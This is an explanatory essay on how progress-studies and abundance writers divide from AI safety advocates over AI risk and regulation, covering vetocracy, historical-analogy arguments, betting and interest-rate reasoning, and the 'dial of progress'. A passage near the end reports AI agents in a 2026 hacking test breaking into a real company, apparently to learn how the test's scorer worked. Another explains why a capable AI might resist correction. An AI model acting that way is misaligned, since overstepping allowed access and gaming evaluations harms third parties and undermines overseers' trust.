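# How the progress and abundance movements divided over AI risk and AI regulation

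## Who are the progress and abundance writers, and what did they share with AI safety advocates?

The progress studies movement looks for the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress in order to speed it up. The abundance movement is a political coalition that wants more housing, energy and infrastructure, and governments able to deliver them. Both are mainly American, they share many writers and organisations, and both blame much of today's scarcity on rules that let too many people block new projects. Many of the people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe agree that such rules hold back housing, power stations and medicines. The disagreement is about AI itself, and about whether governments should write rules for it that they would not write for other technologies.

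### Progress studies

The name dates from July 2019, when Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Cowen reproduced its main passages on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They acknowledged that plenty of scholars study parts of this, but said those scholars rarely work together. For example, psychologists study which tests predict success, sociologists study how people find talent through networks, and economists study the backgrounds that inventors come from, but they don't necessarily attend the same conferences or work together on the practical problem of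 finding and training a country's most talented students. Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would combine this research and recommend what to do.

Some academics took this badly. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) reported that indignant colleagues pointed to the vast amount of existing work, though she thought many crucial questions about economic progress remained unanswered. An early reply, Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019), judged the effort worthwhile even if the science turned out to be inexact.

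The essay produced a community of writers more than a university discipline. Collison keeps a list of what followed, including the online magazine *Works in Progress* and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy. Jason Crawford, a software engineer and start-up founder, began working full-time on his blog *The Roots of Progress* at about the same time, according to the *Progress studies* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The blog has since become an institute that runs the movement's annual conference.

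In a June 2024 debate with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, Crawford described what draws people to the progress movement (Collier and Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*). Some believe the progress of the last few centuries is the best thing that has ever happened to humanity and want it to continue. Others want to defend reason, science and capitalism, or to understand why technological and economic progress has slowed over the last fifty years or so. Their politics also vary. Crawford listed libertarian-leaning advocates of growth as a moral duty, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning enthusiasts for "American dynamism".

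### The abundance movement and its wings

Derek Thompson, a writer at *The Atlantic*, gave the second movement its name after standing in a long, cold line for a Covid test. His essay *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems* called for an "abundance agenda". By 17 January 2022 he was explaining it on public radio, in WBUR's *Is abundance the answer to America's problems?* (2022). Thompson argued that the shortage of tests was a policy choice, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been slow to approve them and the government had ordered them late. He found the same pattern elsewhere. The United States has few doctors per head partly because it restricts training places. New York opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later it took about 17 years to open three. Thompson wanted to combine the left's concern for human welfare, libertarians' suspicion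 of bad rules, and the right's national ambition.

Derek Thompson and Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, turned the idea into a book, *Abundance*, in March 2025. By then, Thompson told Publishers Weekly in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, the idea had expanded from medical supplies, housing and energy to science and technology generally. He summarised the book's history of American liberalism on a podcast, DiResta, Frazier and colleagues' *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order* (2025). In his account, liberals built things from the New Deal to the interstate highways, but went too far and drove roads through poor neighbourhoods. So in the 1960s and 1970s they turned to stopping projects through environmental statutes and lawsuits. Thompson credits that generation with cleaner air and water, but complains that the habit of blocking projects outlasted the problem and now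 holds back the homes and clean energy that liberals say they want.

In *Varieties of Abundance*, the political scientist Steven Teles (2025) divides the movement into factions that share two beliefs: that incumbents such as homeowners and doctors rig rules against newcomers, and that government can no longer carry out complicated tasks. The libertarian wing, which he calls Abundance Dynamism, wants decentralised private innovation with as few permissions as possible, but also a competent state with well-paid staff. Liberal Abundance, which includes Klein and Thompson, wants government to take on large projects and sees obstruction as a fault in liberal institutions that reform can fix. A more moderate Democratic faction is tougher on crime and more tolerant of suburbs. The factions further left are greens who want to build solar farms and dense cities quickly, and socialists who want to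 free the state to plan. On the right, "Dark Abundance" overlaps with the technology faction of Donald Trump's coalition and would rather replace universities and agencies than reform them.

Teles warns that the six varieties are ideal types, and partly a forecast. AI appears in them as a planning tool for socialists, a way to make civil servants more productive, and an instrument of American power. He expected a fight between people keen on digital technology, including AI, and people who think the future lies in physical engineering. But none of the varieties is defined by a view on whether AI might be catastrophically dangerous, and a writer's variety alone does not show their position on AI risk.

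The factions meet at conferences. The first Abundance conference took place in Washington on 9 and 10 October 2024. Thompson was among the speakers, and six policy organisations hosted it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Abundance 2024* (2024). The second, in September 2025, had 13 host organisations and drew over 600 people, according to the foundation's *Aboondance* (2025). Republicans also attended, and Chris Barnard, who leads a conservative environmental group, told the audience that the right needs its own version of abundance, one that puts faith and family first. In *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project*, Barro (2025) found that Barnard's housing goals included smaller minimum lot sizes and fewer compulsory parking spaces, which liberal housing campaigners also want.

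The coalition still has few supporters outside think tanks and legislatures. A producer of the conferences writes in Breakthrough Journal that the YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), who support local building, have been by far the most successful at recruiting ordinary people, and calls wider mobilisation an unsolved problem.

### Vetocracy, in one apartment block

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses "vetocracy" for a system in which so many parties can block action that little gets done. A veto point is any step at which an official, a court or an objector can stop or delay a project. The abundance writers' favourite example is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which makes public bodies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. In 1972, courts extended it to private buildings that need a public permit.

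One example is a developer who wants to build eighty flats on a city car park under the rules that applied until the summer of 2025.

1. The developer applies to the city's planning department. If the city must approve any building that meets its written standards, the Act does not apply. If officials have discretion, over the design for instance, it does. Staff can also send the application back as incomplete.
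2. Staff decide whether the block fits an exemption, such as the one for small sites inside built-up areas. Neighbours can dispute the exemption, first before the city and then in court.
3. If no exemption fits, staff write a preliminary study. An objector who submits substantial evidence for a "fair argument" that the building may significantly harm the environment can force a full environmental impact report, even where the city has contrary evidence.
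4. Consultants draft the report at the developer's expense. Other agencies and the public comment on it, and the city answers the significant objections in writing. This commonly takes a year or more.
5. The planning commission holds a public hearing. It can refuse the permit, ask for fewer storeys or put off the vote.
6. Opponents can appeal to the elected council. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors upheld an appeal of this kind in October 2021, by eight votes to three, and sent back the report on a 495-flat tower planned for a parking lot on Stevenson Street.
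7. Once the city has approved the block and posted its notice, opponents have 30 days to sue. The plaintiff may be a neighbour, a trade union that wants an agreement on labour, or a competing business. A judge who finds the report inadequate can set the approval aside and make the city redo the work.

An opponent can stop a project without winning at any of these steps. Even a weak case can do it by lasting long enough, because the developer keeps paying interest on the land and lenders are reluctant to finance a building that faces a lawsuit. The hearings also favour opponents. Thompson told DiResta and colleagues that the people who attend tend to be richer, whiter and more likely to own their homes. At a meeting in Durham, one woman opposed new housing because a stranger might feed an apple to her diabetic horse. Most of the people who would have lived in the flats do not know that the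 meeting is happening.

Each step in the sequence has a respectable purpose, and nobody designed the sequence to prevent housing, so abundance writers treat it as a warning about rules in general. California exempted much of its urban housing from the Act in June 2025. Semafor's *The A Word* describes the state senator Scott Wiener as a leader of the effort to roll back the Act. Wiener also wrote California's best-known AI safety bills.

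### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI risk

The rationalists are a community that grew up around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, now called *Astral Codex Ten*. They set out to reason better by noticing their own biases, putting probabilities on beliefs and changing their minds when evidence comes in. They were also among the first people outside universities to argue at length about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the subject in the late 2000s.

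Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Collier and Crawford give different accounts of its origins. Crawford wrote that it began with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that the rich should give to the desperately poor, moved on to estimates of lives saved per dollar, and then came to include concern for all future people and therefore preventing human extinction. Collier replied that these concerns existed side by side from the start. At Oxford, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were asking people to pledge money against global poverty, while Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were comparing charities at GiveWell and Yudkowsky was writing about AI. The groups influenced one another but never fully merged. Collier's account better explains why an effective altruist today may spend all day working on malaria and have no firm view about AI.

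AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. Engineers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what a system will aim at in situations unlike its training. The basic argument is that a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, because continuing to run and gaining resources help with almost any goal. If the system were also better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, people might fail to stop it. A second argument concerns misuse, for instance by someone who wants help making a pathogen. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent may still think it one of the largest risks there is.

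Estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", vary enormously. Collier distrusts the term because she has heard conversations in which one person meant extinction and the other meant a future where AI keeps humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve.

AI safety advocates are people who want technical or legal measures against these dangers, and only some of them want to pause AI development. Many advocates, but not all, come from the two communities above.

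### The shared causes

On most other technologies, the AI safety advocates from these circles want what Crawford wants. The shared goals he lists in Collier and Crawford include easier building permits, approval of new nuclear plants, an FDA that makes it easier to develop medicines, more immigration (especially of talented people), and experiments in how to fund science. "We're basically all YIMBYs," Crawford wrote. Collier, who shares an office with a good part of Berkeley's AI safety community, called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible policy mistake. She also noted that Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, funds innovation policy and research on how science works.

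The overlap is clearest in pandemic defence, which the two movements support for different reasons. Effective altruists want far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs in occupied rooms, in case someone releases an engineered disease far deadlier than Covid. Collier remembers telling effective altruist friends that progress people would probably like it too, because colds and flu reduce productivity. About two days later, Crawford tweeted the same argument. Both movements also favour monitoring wastewater for new viruses and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Abundance writers approach the subject through Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid several companies at once to develop Covid vaccines, sped up the trials and arranged for special glass for the vials. Thompson says it cut the record for developing a vaccine from eight or nine years to ten months.

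Some writers belong to both groups. Scott Alexander has long criticised the FDA for keeping useful drugs from patients, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, responded to his notes on the 2024 Progress Conference by arguing in the comments about the price of solar power, desalination and whether new ticket gates had made San Francisco's trains safer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who writes long weekly digests of AI news and thinks extinction is a serious possibility, founded the think tank Balsa Research in 2022. Balsa works on the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built vessels, and has also taken up housing and federal environmental review. Mowshowitz also wants more skilled immigration and faster drug approval.

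The two movements have also shared a venue. The Roots of Progress Institute advertised its first conference on LessWrong (*Progress Conference 2024*, 2024) and held it at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus run by the team behind LessWrong. The conference returned there in 2025 with over 350 people. The third is due to open on 8 October 2026, and the institute thanks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among its sponsors (Roots of Progress Institute, 2026).

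### Where Crawford saw the difference

In Collier and Crawford, Crawford suggested why two groups that agree on so much disagree about AI. He thought effective altruists see progress as nearly unstoppable. On that view, resisting it as hard as possible might gain a decade or two in which to prevent extinction, and would otherwise do little harm. Progress people see it as fragile. Bursts of invention before the Industrial Revolution died out, and the slowdown of recent decades suggests to them that the current one could too. People who believe this will be much more afraid of rules that slow progress.

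He also contrasted experiment with planning. He called the EA outlook technocratic, meaning that educated experts do and should run things, and his own side Hayekian, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that competition reveals what no planner could know. EA donors use spreadsheets to estimate a project's expected value, while progress donors look for "brilliant people with crazy ideas". In forecasting, effective altruists will assign a probability to almost anything, but progress people often cite Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty too deep for meaningful probabilities.

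Collier agreed that models leave things out, but wrote that building one forces her to check her instincts, and that money spent on brilliant people with crazy ideas can't go to charities that save lives at a fairly well-known price. She rejected the claim that AI is unknowable. Most arguments for AI risk, she argued, concern technologies that exist today and how they may perform over the next few years or decades, and refusing to make any forecast means claiming that nobody can tell an imminent upheaval from centuries of business as usual. She also objected that society can steer technology as well as speed it up or slow it down, which Crawford granted in principle.

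The contrast between fragile and unstoppable progress seems the more accurate of the two. "Bottom-up" describes Crawford and the libertarians well but the rest of the coalition badly. Teles finds that all the abundance factions want to give officials more freedom to use expert judgement, and the socialists among them want central planning. Effective altruists have no common position on AI policy, as Collier said repeatedly.

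Progress and abundance writers who oppose AI safety regulation expect it to hold back AI as reviews, permits and lawsuits held back housing and nuclear power. AI safety advocates, many of whom also want to remove those reviews and permits, answer that AI may be able to kill everyone and therefore needs rules that apartment buildings don't.

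## Does the good record of past technology tell us that AI is safe?

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue from history. People feared the printing press, electric light and the car, yet almost nobody would now give them up. If those fears were mostly unfounded, anyone alarmed about AI ought to explain why it is different.

### The argument, step by step

Cowen (2023) gave the best-known version in an essay of 27 March, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks most Americans alive today have lived "outside of history", because their country dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology arrived. He expects AI to end that, and compares it with the printing press, which enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what the press would do, and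 Cowen thinks nobody today can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Ten weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a more combative version, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that every important technology from electric light to the Internet has set off a moral panic, and that AI has set off another. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error". AI, he says, is code that people build, own and control. In his view, evolution has not given it a drive to survive, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He expects people to deal with misuse by inventing more technology. Guzman (2023) reported one of his examples, a system that would counter AI fakes by letting people verify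 themselves and genuine content.

The Abundance Institute, a think tank, focuses on the fear of AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They trace the AI technopanic from June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot was sentient, to June 2023, when *Time* ran a cover on "The End of Humanity". They blame news outlets that compete for the most outlandish claim and worry that frightened politicians will pass rules that stop useful inventions.

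Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The major technologies of the past frightened people but did far more good than harm.
2. Nobody could predict their long-run effects, and the people who predicted ruin were usually wrong.
3. AI is a technology like the others, and people will control it as they control the others.
4. So AI will probably do far more good than harm, and nobody has good grounds for expecting it to kill everyone.
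5. Delay has costs of its own, so developers should go ahead.

Cowen relies mainly on the claim about prediction, and Andreessen on the claim about control. Cowen also has an argument that doesn't depend on past inventions. He thinks the quiet decades are ending anyway because American power is under strain, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are. If Americans hold back from AI, he argues, they may get the upheaval without the benefits, and perhaps face a Chinese version of it.

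Among the optimists, Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors grant that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly. People can panic about a real danger, so the existence of a panic doesn't show how serious the danger is. The list of past panics is also selective, since Andreessen takes his from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive.

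### Does uncertainty favour safety?

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 per cent, so he too thought survival more likely, but he argued that ignorance doesn't support a forecast of safety or any other forecast.

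Alexander tried to find a better argument behind Cowen's words. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions very rarely kill humanity, so people should assume the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. In response, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because there was no record of anything like it.

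Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one possibility among many, since he wrote that all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely". The aliens might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, but listing more possibilities does not make the fatal one less likely, because they are not equally probable. Extinction could also come about through many specific scenarios, and if there were twenty separate ones, each with a half-per-cent chance, together they would come to 10 per cent.

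The last possibility was that people should treat an unproven danger as nonexistent. Alexander recalled doctors who said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that ignorance does not imply safety. His criticism also applies to Cowen's own forecast, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, Cowen can't know that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. But Alexander's alternative, that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, is not much better. Applied to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", this rule gives a total of 150 per cent. The answer depends on how someone divides up the future, which was his own objection to the list of alien endings. He also doesn't address Cowen's claim that the quiet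 decades are over whatever Americans do, though that claim is about whether a country can stand still and could be true even if AI were extremely dangerous.

### A good average and a bad case

Cowen could reply that he is arguing from knowledge of how earlier technologies turned out on average, not from ignorance. Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who favours more housing and cheap energy, addressed this argument in "The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy", published in his newsletter Slow Boring in response to a later Andreessen essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Yglesias agrees that technological progress is almost certainly the main reason human life has improved, but he considers it a fallacy to infer that each new technology is good. He points out that fentanyl producers have become much more productive over the past decade, and that the invention of cigarettes did people little good. Ships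 that could cross the ocean were a great advance for Europeans but terrible for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

Yglesias also thinks activists in the 1970s made nuclear power far too expensive, and is angry about it. But he still doesn't want power companies to flush their waste down the toilet or Walmart to sell tactical nuclear weapons. He thinks the right amount of regulation can be much lower than the current amount without being zero.

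Some AI safety advocates call the same mistake a "bucket error", which means treating several different things as one because they share a mental bucket. "Technology" covers glucose monitors, ploughs, computer viruses and nerve gas. They all increase what somebody can do but have little else in common, so we can infer very little about what AI will do from the fact that it is a technology. People who distrust technology in general make the same error in the other direction. Admirers of progress also tend to leave weapons off their lists of technologies, although governments have banned chemical weapons without leaving the world worse off.

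"New technology is usually good" is still a sensible rule of thumb. People often dread an invention and then use it ten years later without a thought, so it makes sense to correct for pessimism. But the rule works badly for dangers that are rare and irreversible. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Alexander's story about a security guard in a building that burglars hardly ever visit, who dismisses every noise as the wind. He is right almost every time, but he will be wrong on the one night when the owner needs him. Similarly, if AI had a 90 per cent chance of being the best invention in history and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would probably turn out well but still be far too dangerous.

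The good record of past technologies, such as electricity, also includes a great deal of safety work. Crawford, in Collier and Crawford, credits Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, with the engineering that made electrical parts, building materials and firefighting equipment safer. He thinks fires became much less common only because of that work. Since engineers spent decades making a dangerous technology safer, electricity's record doesn't show that it would have been safe without them.

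One of Yglesias's readers thought he was attacking a straw man. The reader wrote that most techno-optimists don't believe all progress is good, only that activists and officials are unfit to decide which progress to allow. This position is more reasonable, but it is about the competence of regulators, and a person could hold it and still think AI is very dangerous.

### What should AI be compared with?

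The answer can depend largely on what a person compares AI to. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed humanity. He also counts about a dozen times when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. Writers on LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

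The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed turning counts like these into estimates by adding one to the number of times something has happened, adding two to the number of times it could have happened, and dividing the first total by the second. The additions prevent a short record from producing an estimate of exactly zero or 100 per cent. The table uses Alexander's counts for inventions and species, and an illustrative count of ten for major types of weapon.

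| Comparison | Cases | Ended in extinction | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1/102, about 1% |
| Major types of weapon | 10 | 0 | 1/12, about 8% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 13/14, about 93% |

Unlike the inventions in the top row, an advanced AI might make plans and act on them. The zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. Near misses and smaller disasters would be better evidence.

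The estimate is higher for weapons than for inventions only because there are fewer weapons. Comparing AI to weapons does take into account the mass killing that lists of useful inventions leave out, and the treaties that followed. But weapons makers intend to do harm, while most AI developers are trying to make something useful. A bomb also needs a person to decide to use it, whereas part of the fear about AI is that it could do harm without anyone deciding that it should.

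The count of successor species is the least reliable. Fossils do not show that each species killed the one before it, and some populations may have evolved into the next species. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily destroy the mice around them. Evolution also shaped the successor species to compete for food and territory, whereas engineers try to train AI systems to follow instructions.

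Suppose someone gives a weight of 90 per cent to the comparison between AI and other inventions, and 10 per cent to the comparison with a successor species. Their combined estimate of the risk is about 10 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the successor species comparison. If the objections persuade them to cut the risk under that comparison from 93 to 30 per cent, the combined estimate falls to about 4 per cent. So even a small weight on the successor species comparison has a large effect on the estimate. To decide how much weight it deserves, people have to examine AI systems themselves, to see whether they pursue aims that nobody gave them and whether their developers can correct them.

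### Refusing to give a number

Crawford reported that many progress writers refuse to put a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe because they regard the uncertainty as Knightian, meaning that it can't be quantified. Collier and Crawford discuss a case that supports this view. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom once thought humanity might have to build human-level AI sooner to protect itself against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a sign that it is hard to predict even which technology will be more dangerous.

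Collier concedes that she doesn't know what the world will look like in a million years and has no good way to influence it. She also thinks that probabilities of doom can create a false sense of rigour, and that her own community is probably getting the question wrong on the whole. But she denies that the risk is unknowable. She finds the claim that the evidence against catastrophe is overwhelming more plausible than the claim that nobody can know. If an opponent made the first claim, the two sides would be arguing about particular facts.

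Collier's argument is stronger. A government that leaves AI alone because nobody knows the odds is acting as if they were low, just as one that bans it is acting as if they were high. Knightian uncertainty supports neither policy, though it is a good reason to distrust the difference between an estimate of 20 per cent and one of 33. Crawford doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says that it creates risks, as any new technology does, and that he is wary of assuming progress is automatically good.

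### Cowen asks for models and bets

According to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen argued that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case, in particular with formal models of the kind that economists and climate scientists publish. A model sets out its assumptions as equations, so critics can change one and see how much the result changes. This would help, because two people with the same estimate may have quite different reasons for it, but it would not supply the missing facts about how future systems will behave. The request also seems at odds with Cowen's own essay, which recommended "radical agnosticism" and warned that long argument produces "an illusion of predictability". He might reject a formal model of AI risk on the grounds that nobody can foresee such things.

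Cowen's other challenge to people worried about AI is to bet money on their fears. He returned to it in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, where he quoted the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. He also sees some chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen suggested keeping most of your savings in shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only after a crash. Cowen thinks most bad AI scenarios include a period of obvious trouble, when the owner could cash in. Few worriers buy these puts, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be that bad.

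A critic on Twitter replied that by the time anyone worries about a takeover, AI will already control all infrastructure. Cowen pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic was already worried, and asked why the evidence that persuaded him wouldn't also persuade investors as it accumulated. Other people said they didn't know which shares to bet against, and Cowen answered that in that case the danger can't be very systemic.

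Suppose a put option costs $5,000 a year and pays $500,000 in a crash. Leaving aside its value as insurance, it is worth buying if there is more than a 1 per cent chance each year of a crash that leaves the exchanges open and the buyer alive. The chance of extinction does not affect this calculation. Cowen's challenge is therefore fair for people who expect a series of worsening public disasters, but it has much less force against someone like Chivers, who mostly expects a boom and fears a sudden disaster.

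Yglesias gave a similar answer in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), where he wrote that the investment advice he has had from safety advocates was mostly bullish. He bought shares in the chip maker Nvidia on their advice, but didn't follow their suggestion to get a job at the AI company Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended options that pay off if the whole market rises sharply. Safety advocates believe that AI will become enormously powerful and might therefore kill everyone. The power matters more to an investor, so they make much the same trades as extreme optimists. People who think AI is a bubble disagree with both groups.

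Strange Loop Canon lists two usual replies to Cowen, that markets can't foresee such an event and that "we bought Nvidia". Cowen doesn't accept the Nvidia reply, because shareholders can be completely wrong about the world and still earn a normal return. The profits do suggest that safety advocates recognized early how much AI would matter, but they aren't evidence that AI is dangerous. Yglesias admits it is "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

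### Could a market price extinction?

The prices of share options don't reflect the risk of human extinction, because if everyone dies, the seller of a put never pays and the buyer never collects. Cheap puts show that investors don't expect a crash soon, but they are not evidence that humanity will survive.

Investors may react to other fears about AI, such as an economic crisis in which people are still around to buy and sell. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, Krugman mentions a memo by Citrini Research, written as if from 2028, about an AI-driven crisis of this kind in 2026 and 2027. Reports said the memo had contributed to a fall in share prices, though Krugman did not know whether this was true.

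Interest rates are more promising. Someone who expects the world to end in 2030 has no reason to save for 2040 and every reason to borrow and spend now. If enough people thought this way, interest rates would rise. In a standard formula the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate, and with γ at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 5 per cent adds three. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a catastrophe or a boom, and many safety advocates think both are possible. If rates are low, investors probably expect neither soon, though they might be wrong.

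Two people could also bet directly. The sceptic would pay the worrier now, and the worrier would repay more later if the world still existed. This works only if the worrier enjoys spending the money in the meantime and the sceptic trusts that the worrier will have enough left to repay.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

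This is evidence against the claim that people control AI as they control other machines. Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and compared it to a toaster. Whether or not the agents wanted anything, they worked towards an end in ways a toaster cannot. He also complained that people worried about AI offer no testable hypothesis, but they have long predicted that capable systems will take unauthorised steps when doing so helps them reach a goal, and these agents did.

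A break-in at one company is far less serious than human extinction, and it does not change the good record of the printing press or electricity. It also gives some support to Cowen's expectation that AI trouble will become public through cyberincidents well before any catastrophe. He suspects that his opponents find such trouble too mundane to care about, even if it costs $100 billion.

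## Can one favour faster progress in general and caution on AI?

A person can want more flats, more reactors and faster drug approval and also want AI companies to be careful, as Zvi Mowshowitz does. These goals are compatible, but they may be hard to pursue together in politics. If voters and officials can't keep the subjects separate, frightening them about AI also makes it harder to build flats.

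Mowshowitz described this problem in a June 2023 essay about Cowen and Andreessen. He considered both men highly intelligent and well-meaning, but thought they had just published bizarrely poor arguments against worrying about AI. He guessed that they believed in a single "Dial of Progress".

### How the dial is supposed to work

When people can act more freely without asking permission, whether to build a power station or train an AI model, they build and invent more, but more accidents and job losses follow. Restricting that freedom prevents some of those harms, but people never find out what they would otherwise have built or invented.

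According to the theory, political caution about one subject spreads to others. Someone who warns that AI might kill everyone wants to restrict one technology, but the public hears that technology in general is dangerous and that somebody should control it. Restrictions then grow everywhere, including on AI, where the new rules favour established companies and hamper harmless everyday uses without preventing extinction.

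People who believe this, and who also believe that a society with the dial turned down will decay, see little point in fine distinctions. In private they may want an exception for the few AI systems that could be catastrophic, and may even help to arrange one with laboratories and officials. In public they cheer for progress and judge an argument by whether it turns the dial up or down, regardless of whether it is true. Mowshowitz thought that they were losing on housing and energy and had come to see AI as their last hope. A reader of his newsletter suggested that this was because reform elsewhere needs many people to agree, while one person in a basement can still advance software.

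Mowshowitz presented the theory to a wider audience that August in the EconTalk episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023). He argued that the debate was shallow because people assumed everyone must be either for or against technological progress.

### The Covid parallel

His evidence that Cowen thinks this way came from an exchange on 31 March 2020. Robin Hanson had proposed reducing the total harm from Covid by letting small groups choose to catch it and then isolate. Cowen associated Hanson's name with the weak Dutch lockdown, which let many people fall ill. Hanson objected that he had never argued for letting the virus spread unchecked. Cowen replied that Hanson's plan would lead to that in practice, because "it is not a technocracy where you are in charge" and governments could send only "a very blunt set of messages".

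Mowshowitz thinks Cowen was largely right about Covid, since most people who argued about it either always wanted more restrictions or always wanted fewer. But advice on masks, surfaces, outdoor meetings and singing became more sensible, and he credits the people who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the stupid one. One of his readers blamed the crude messaging on elites who assumed the public couldn't follow an argument, and who announced that masks didn't work when they could have explained that masks were scarce and health workers needed them most.

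The reader's point is a serious objection to acting on the theory, because people who expect politics to be crude and simplify their message to suit help to make it that way.

### What Mowshowitz would do with the dial

Given the choice, Mowshowitz would "crank that sucker as high as it can go". He admits that this might get everyone killed sooner, but he thinks that people in a richer and more hopeful society would have more time to think, more to protect, and less pressure to rush ahead with AI. He later made a similar point about housing in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, saying that greater prosperity could make people care more about existential risks.

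Since he and the people he was criticising both wanted faster progress in general, he offered them some trades. Both sides could drop the slogans and work out how far the theory is true. People worried about AI could put less effort into alarming the public and more into persuading laboratories and officials, if optimists would support them there. Instead of asking companies to slow down, they could ask them to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He took this idea from Crawford and from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Finally, the worriers could campaign harder for housing, energy and immigration. In return, optimists would shift their own efforts to those causes and would not discuss extinction in public if the subject bored them, as Cowen had said it bored him.

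Nobody could enforce this bargain. In Collier and Crawford, Collier describes effective altruists as "very fractious people" who lack the discipline that movements usually need, and the progress movement doesn't want a central authority. The worriers would also give up more, because they would lose public persuasion, which they would need to pass any law that the AI companies opposed.

### Did he read their minds correctly?

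Mowshowitz was inferring other people's motives, and neither Cowen nor Andreessen seems to have answered him publicly. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought it more likely that both men had picked their conclusion long before considering the arguments. Another pointed out that Cowen makes careful distinctions about immigration and about how capable the state should be. Mowshowitz replied that Cowen rightly fears a backlash on those subjects, and that even someone who believes in one dial must allow some nuance. This reply makes the theory hard to test, because if it can explain both Cowen's bluntness about AI and his care about immigration, it is unclear what he could write that would count against it.

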